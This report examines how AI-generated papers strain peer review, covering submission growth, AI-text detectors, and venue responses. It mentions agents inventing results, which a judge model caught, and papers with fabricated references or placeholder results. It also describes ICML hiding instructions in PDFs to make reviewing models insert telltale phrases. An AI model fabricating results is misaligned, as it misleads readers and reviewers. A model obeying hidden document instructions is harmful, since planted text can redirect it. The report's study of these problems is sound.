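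Tests with planted errors reveal little about the risk that an AI reviewer will accept the same false claims as the system it checks. Queen and colleagues chose an auditor from the GPT family for their automated test because Claude models had inserted the errors. This was a sensible precaution, but a model that inserts an error on request can recognize the claim as false. A system that makes its own mistake has usually treated the false claim as true, and a similar model may do the same. Detection rates for planted errors therefore probably overstate how well AI reviewers detect natural ones.

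DiscoveryAgent made one such mistake in a project on immune cells. It needed to find families of related genes, and grouped genes whose names began with the same letters. Many unrelated genes have names that begin with "CD", for example. The system's built-in reviewer missed the error, which reached the conclusions and was found in a later audit. The reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.6, as did the agents that planned and carried out that round. This single case doesn't show that the shared model was to blame, because a reviewer from another model family might have missed the error too.

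Using a checker from a different model family should reduce shared errors but probably won't eliminate them, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The checker's method also matters. In the reproduction test by Liu, Pei and colleagues, Claude models did the work and another Claude model judged it, yet the judge caught invented results on both sides. It could compare the agents' claims with their actual output, so it did not have to rely on its own view of what was plausible. Shared errors are a greater danger when the checker has to decide whether an experiment was well designed, because it can't look up the answer in a file.

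None of these experiments measured how often models from the same family miss the same natural errors. Researchers could measure this by having models from several families check the same AI-written papers, using faults that people have confirmed. If each model missed 40% of the faults and the misses were independent, two models would both miss 16%. If the share missed by both were close to 40%, the second model would be catching almost none of the faults that the first missed.

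In ResearchArena, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each reviewed all 117 papers, including their own. Comparing those reviews could show whether a model is more lenient towards its own papers, after allowing for how harsh it is in general. A mistake that all three models missed would go unnoticed unless a person or a new experiment found it.

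## What happens when papers outnumber reviewers

An automated reviewer can score a paper in minutes, but people still have to judge whether an experiment tests what it should. Most of these people are volunteers, and at the large machine-learning conferences the number of papers is growing faster than that of reviewers.

### The price of a paper and the price of a review

The coding agents tested by Zhang and colleagues wrote papers for about $9 each, and FARS wrote them for about $1,120 each. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews, or about four for each paper that it did not reject at the outset. Suppose a review takes four hours and an expert's time is worth $50 an hour. Four reviews would then take 16 hours of expert time worth $800, none of which the author pays for. That is nearly 90 times the cost of producing the $9 paper and about 70% of the cost of producing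 the FARS paper.

FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours, or about 67 a week. If each paper takes 16 hours to review, keeping up with this one system would require 27 full-time reviewers. Tang and colleagues asked each of their 88 selected reviewers to review 5 to 10 papers, which would have produced at least 440 reviews, but after three weeks they had only 282.

### How fast submissions are growing

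ICLR published these totals for its last two conferences.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | +18% |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | +99% |

The number of submissions per reviewer therefore rose by 42% in one year. The conference accepted about 1,650 more papers than in 2025, but its acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%.

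ICLR 2027 may have received three times as many submissions as ICLR 2026. In an October social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put the number at 60,000 and shared a screenshot of another post, which said that ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier ICLR conferences combined. ICLR had not posted an official count on its blog by late November, and Hiemstra's figure may include abstracts that never became full papers. If 60,000 papers each need four reviews, ICLR would need about 57,000 reviewers at the 2026 rate of 4.2 reviews per reviewer.

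Other venues have grown too. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by 75% between 2023 and 2025, according to *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). Sources disagree on the total for ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) mentions a study of 24,661 submissions, while argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* puts the total at over 33,000. The smaller number may leave out withdrawn papers.

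AI is only one cause of this growth. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* lists 67 submissions in 2013, 490 in 2017 and 1,013 in 2018, so submissions had already doubled in a year long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. ICLR says much of the field's growth came before AI tools could play a real part in research. It also points to competition for jobs and to researchers resubmitting a backlog of rejected papers.

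Preprint counts also reflect a mixture of causes. Kusumegi and colleagues, cited by Gartenberg and colleagues, found that authors who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints across arXiv and two other servers than those who did not. Some of that gap could exist because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner.

### AI-written text and AI-made papers

Text detectors cannot distinguish a paper by a scientist who ran an experiment and used a language model to tidy the report from one that an AI scientist system produced and a person submitted. They estimate how much a model shaped the wording, and they miss any use of AI in choosing the question, writing the code or analyzing the data.

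Surveys suggest that help with writing is the more common use of AI. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* reports on a *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics, in which 28% had used AI to edit their papers and about 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarize other articles. Another study estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. None of these figures measures how many papers an AI system produced from start to finish.

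Reviewers also use AI. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated. The estimate comes from Pangram, a company that makes an AI-text detector, and covers reviews for ICLR 2026 written in late 2025.

Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test in which Pangram's tool wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts. If those rates hold for conference reviews, fewer than 80 of the roughly 16,000 reviews behind the 21% would be false alarms, so detector error would explain little of the total. Errors matter more when an organizer wants to punish someone, because even a tool this accurate could lead to false accusations over as many as 20 papers at a conference of ICLR's size. A correct flag can also mislead, since a reviewer may have read the paper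 closely and then used a model to turn rough notes into prose.

ICLR ran two detectors on its reviews and told area chairs which ones both had marked as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated the flag as one sign of possible low quality.

### Five years at one journal

The most detailed evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal whose editors examined their own records. Gartenberg and colleagues analyzed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They used the AI detector Pangram to score each submission's abstract from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, they found that the abstract's score was a reasonable guide to the rest of the paper.

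Submissions rose by 42%, about twice the increase during the COVID-19 pandemic. The calculation compares January 2022 to November 2023 with the next two years, so the baseline includes ChatGPT's first year, although the editors describe the rise as growth since ChatGPT's release. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell over the period, and those with more AI writing accounted for the whole increase. But some authors who would have submitted anyway must have started using AI, so the editors can't tell how many of the extra papers exist because of AI.

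The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. Readability is measured in standard deviations from the journal's long-run average.

| AI score of the abstract | Under 15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Rejected without review | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Invited to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Average readability | 0.04 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −1.27 |

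Papers that used AI lightly did no worse, while those that used it heavily had much worse results. The readability score is based on word and sentence length, so it measures how hard the prose is to read, not the quality of the argument. AI-assisted abstracts did better on other measures, with less passive voice and more specific detail. This may be why editors can find such papers smooth but unconvincing. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a gloss, "but the underlying argument isn't quite there."

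The extra rejections don't show that AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the editors' decision. Heavy AI use may mostly be a sign of authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway, including some who used AI to try to save a weak manuscript.

Career incentives also seem to matter. After a 2005 ranking began to count papers in certain journals, some business schools published more in them. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions rose by roughly one more paper per school at the more responsive schools than at the others. This difference came entirely from papers with AI scores above 15%. Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives noisy, and excluding schools in mainland China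 and Hong Kong shrinks the effect by a third.

More than 30% of the journal's recent reviews also show some AI writing. These reviews focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same manuscript, after accounting for each reviewer's habits. This is worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to judge soundness. The shift had no detectable effect on decisions, perhaps because editors ignored those reviews or relied on their own reading.

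The journal has kept up by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Most of the abstracts it publishes still show little sign of AI writing.

### How weak submissions dilute what a venue accepts

A venue can become less reliable even if its reviewers are as good as before. In an invented example, a conference receives 10,000 submissions, of which 30% are sound. Its reviewers accept 60% of the sound papers and 15% of the unsound ones. The next year, it receives 10,000 more submissions than before, but only 5% of the additional papers are sound.

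| | Sound, accepted | Unsound, accepted | Share of accepted papers that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 | 1,800 | 1,050 | 37% |
| Additional 10,000 | 300 | 1,425 | 83% |
| All 20,000 | 2,100 | 2,475 | 54% |

The base rate of sound submissions has fallen from 30% to 17.5%. Although reviewers judge each kind of paper as they did before, this drop lowers the positive predictive value of acceptance (the share of accepted papers that are sound) from 63% to 46%, so most papers the conference accepts are now unsound.

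The conference also has 4,575 accepted papers instead of 2,850. If it has room for only 2,850 and chooses among them at random, about 1,310 sound papers will get in, compared with 1,800 the year before, and unsound papers will fill the nearly 500 places that sound ones lost.

Reviewing would probably also get worse, because each reviewer would have twice as many papers or the conference would have to recruit less experienced people. If reviewers accepted 50% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones, 65% of the accepted papers would be unsound.

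No venue knows the real values of these quantities, and the NeurIPS experiments with two committees are consistent with many combinations of them. The additional papers might also be better than the example assumes. At *Organization Science*, papers with the heaviest AI writing received invitations to revise about a quarter as often as papers with the least. This suggests a lower base rate, but invitations to revise don't measure soundness.

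### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

The dilution example assumes that authors and reviewers don't change their behavior. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu and colleagues model what happens if both respond to incentives. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, which they design to please reviewers, and exploratory work, which takes more effort and may go unrecognized. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check. People and machines can do all four kinds of work.

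In the main numerical example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, so the author's expected payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work. That cost is 0.1 for acceptance-oriented work and 0.2 for exploratory work.

| | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented work | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

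Let y be the share of reviews that are proxy assessments. The advantage of acceptance-oriented work is then −0.1 + 0.4y, which becomes positive once y passes 25%. Let x be the share of authors who do such work. Acceptance-oriented authors add to reviewers' workload, so the advantage of proxy review is −0.2 + 0.4x, which becomes positive once x passes 50%. Each practice spreads when it pays better than the alternative:

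dx/dt = x(1 − x)(−0.1 + 0.4y)

dy/dt = ρ·y(1 − y)(−0.2 + 0.4x)

Here ρ is how fast reviewers adapt relative to authors. If both shares start below their thresholds, they fall towards zero, and the community settles into exploratory work with careful review. If both start above, they rise towards 100%. If only one starts above its threshold, the result depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster.

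Venues accept 65% of papers in both final states, so publication counts look identical. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper 0.6. The scientific value per submission is therefore 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the proxy state. This 40% loss follows from the assumed values, and the proxy state would be better if acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 each.

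The careful state can become unstable when papers take less time to write. If an acceptance-oriented author can write two papers in the time an exploratory author writes one, the acceptance-oriented author's payoff is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 even when every reviewer is careful, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory author.

A community needs a large intervention to escape the proxy state. In the example, it is sure to recover if an outside body pays for careful assessment of more than 75% of submissions, or if careful reviewers receive a reward worth more than 0.2 for as long as necessary. A temporary reward can work only if it lasts until enough people have changed their behaviour for the new practices to continue without it.

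The numbers are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning rather than a forecast. Real authors also mix strategies and care about more than acceptance. The vicious circle depends on both links. In one test, Liu and colleagues removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, and the community returned to careful review from both starting points they tried. The experience of *Organization Science* suggests that a venue can weaken this link. Consistent with the model, the journal received more papers and more AI-written reviews, but it recruited enough editors to keep their workloads roughly stable, and the AI-written reviews did not measurably change its decisions.

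### What each response changes

This table compares responses using the example with 20,000 submissions. The effects are invented, and every row except the last assumes that reviewers' error rates stay the same.

| Response | Papers to review | Sound, accepted | Unsound, accepted | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 2,100 | 2,475 | 54% |
| Authors disclose AI use, and nobody acts on it | 20,000 | 2,100 | 2,475 | 54% |
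| A cap removes half of the additional papers at random | 15,000 | 1,950 | 1,763 | 47% |
| Early checks remove 30% of unsound papers and 1% of sound ones | 15,015 | 2,079 | 1,733 | 45% |
| Reviewers accept half as many unsound papers | 20,000 | 2,100 | 1,238 | 37% |

Rules on disclosing AI use are already common. Undark reports that a 2024 study found guidance on generative AI at 87 of the top 100 scientific journals. The publisher PLOS asks authors to name the tools, explain how they checked the output, and state which parts of the work the tools affected. Disclosure helps if a reviewer uses it to decide what to examine, for example by asking for the logs of an AI-run experiment. But it doesn't reduce the number of papers, as Gartenberg and colleagues point out, and it depends on authors being honest when they have little to gain from it.

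**Caps** on submissions reduce the number of papers directly. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions. It also allowed each author only one paper on which no author had the publication record needed to review. According to ICLR, the organizers reject excess papers at random until every author is within the limits.

The cap of 20 would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors in 2026. The other limit applies more widely, because about 20% of that year's submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. But only about 40% of these, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors with more than one such paper, and the limit would still have let each of them submit one. The papers without a qualified reviewer that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

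ICLR admits that some papers in this group were excellent, and that authors may get round the rule by offering co-authorship to a qualified researcher who did none of the work. ICLR has not yet published results. If 60,000 papers did arrive under the new limits, the limits did not stop the growth, though the total might have been higher without them.

Since October 2025, the computer-science section of the preprint server arXiv has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere before authors post them. A language model can write such papers without running experiments. The rule spares arXiv's moderators some work but leaves the checking to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers.

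A submission fee would discourage authors from submitting generated papers in bulk. Suppose a paper costs $9 to generate and has a 10% chance of acceptance. The author spends an average of $90 per acceptance, and a $100 fee would raise this to $1,090. A careful author with a 40% chance would pay an average of $250 in fees per acceptance. But $100 is a much greater obstacle for a student in a poor country than for a company, so a fair scheme would need waivers.

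**Early checks** can remove papers before reviewers spend time on them. ICLR ran software on its 2026 submissions that looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs and then programme chairs examined the flagged references. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and ICLR rejected those with confirmed fabricated references. Reviewers alone don't reliably catch fabricated references, since 100 were found in accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers.

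Some faults are even easier to find. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, searched for papers that describe their own results as placeholders or leave blanks where results should be. He lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten preprints on arXiv. One states that its values are "simulated placeholder results" that should be replaced with real measurements. Shah stresses that such text doesn't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

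The 30% in the table is probably too high for a whole conference. In 2026, ICLR rejected 779 papers, or 4% of submissions, at this stage for all reasons combined. Authors can also run a reference checker themselves and correct the bibliography without improving the research.

**Rules for reviewers** are meant to reduce the error rates. ICML 2026 had two policies. One banned the use of language models in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them for help but not to judge the paper or write the review. To catch violations, the organizers hid instructions in the PDFs that would make a model insert telltale phrases. According to the blog argmin, they checked about 800 flagged reviews by hand and rejected around 500 papers whose authors had broken the ban. The blog's objections are that this adds work for people who turned to AI because they were overworked, and that reviewers will learn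 to remove the hidden text.

Voss reports that average scores under the two ICML policies differed by 0.002 points. The difference may be small because many reviewers ignored the rules, or because the help that was permitted made little difference to their scores. Similar averages don't show that the reviews were equally accurate, because one group could have accepted more unsound papers and rejected more sound ones.

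ICLR also requires authors to review in proportion to how much they submit. The number of reviews therefore grows with the number of papers, but the requirement doesn't ensure that the new reviewers are experts.

**AI-assisted review** could add more capacity than any of these, but its effect on the arithmetic is the least certain. Halving the false positive rate would bring the example back to 37%, but the automated reviewers tested so far accept about half of the papers that a conference rejected. Tools that help a person search code and logs look more promising. ICLR has also begun offering authors an AI tool to use before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, cites positive feedback from other conferences. The tool will raise the base rate if it leads authors to rerun faulty experiments, but it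 will make reviewers' work harder if authors only reword the claims it questions.

### Authors writing in a second language

A rule against AI writing would also affect researchers who do sound work but struggle to describe it in English. Roy Perlis, editor of the journal *JAMA+AI*, told Undark that for some scientists these tools are "a game changer". Thiel (2026) argues in *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review*, a reply to the *Organization Science* study, that AI is not the root of every problem in academic publishing and could help remove long-standing barriers.

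Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign of this benefit in editors' decisions. Teams whose members all worked in countries where English is not the main language had a rejection rate before review about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after allowing for readability and AI use. Heavier AI writing did not narrow the gap. Among papers that reached reviewers, going from no AI writing to all AI writing was associated with a change close to zero in these teams' rejection rate, compared with an 11-point rise for other teams.

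The comparison can't show how the same manuscript would have fared without AI. Authors with the weakest English may use AI most, which would hide a benefit. The study also grouped teams by where they worked, not by their native language. It didn't measure the money and time authors saved on translation and editing.

Papers with AI scores between 15% and 30% did as well as those with lower scores, so light use of AI, such as for translation, may do no harm. A venue that rejected papers because a detector flagged them could turn away a sound study because a model had translated it, even though the study would pass a check of its references, data and code.
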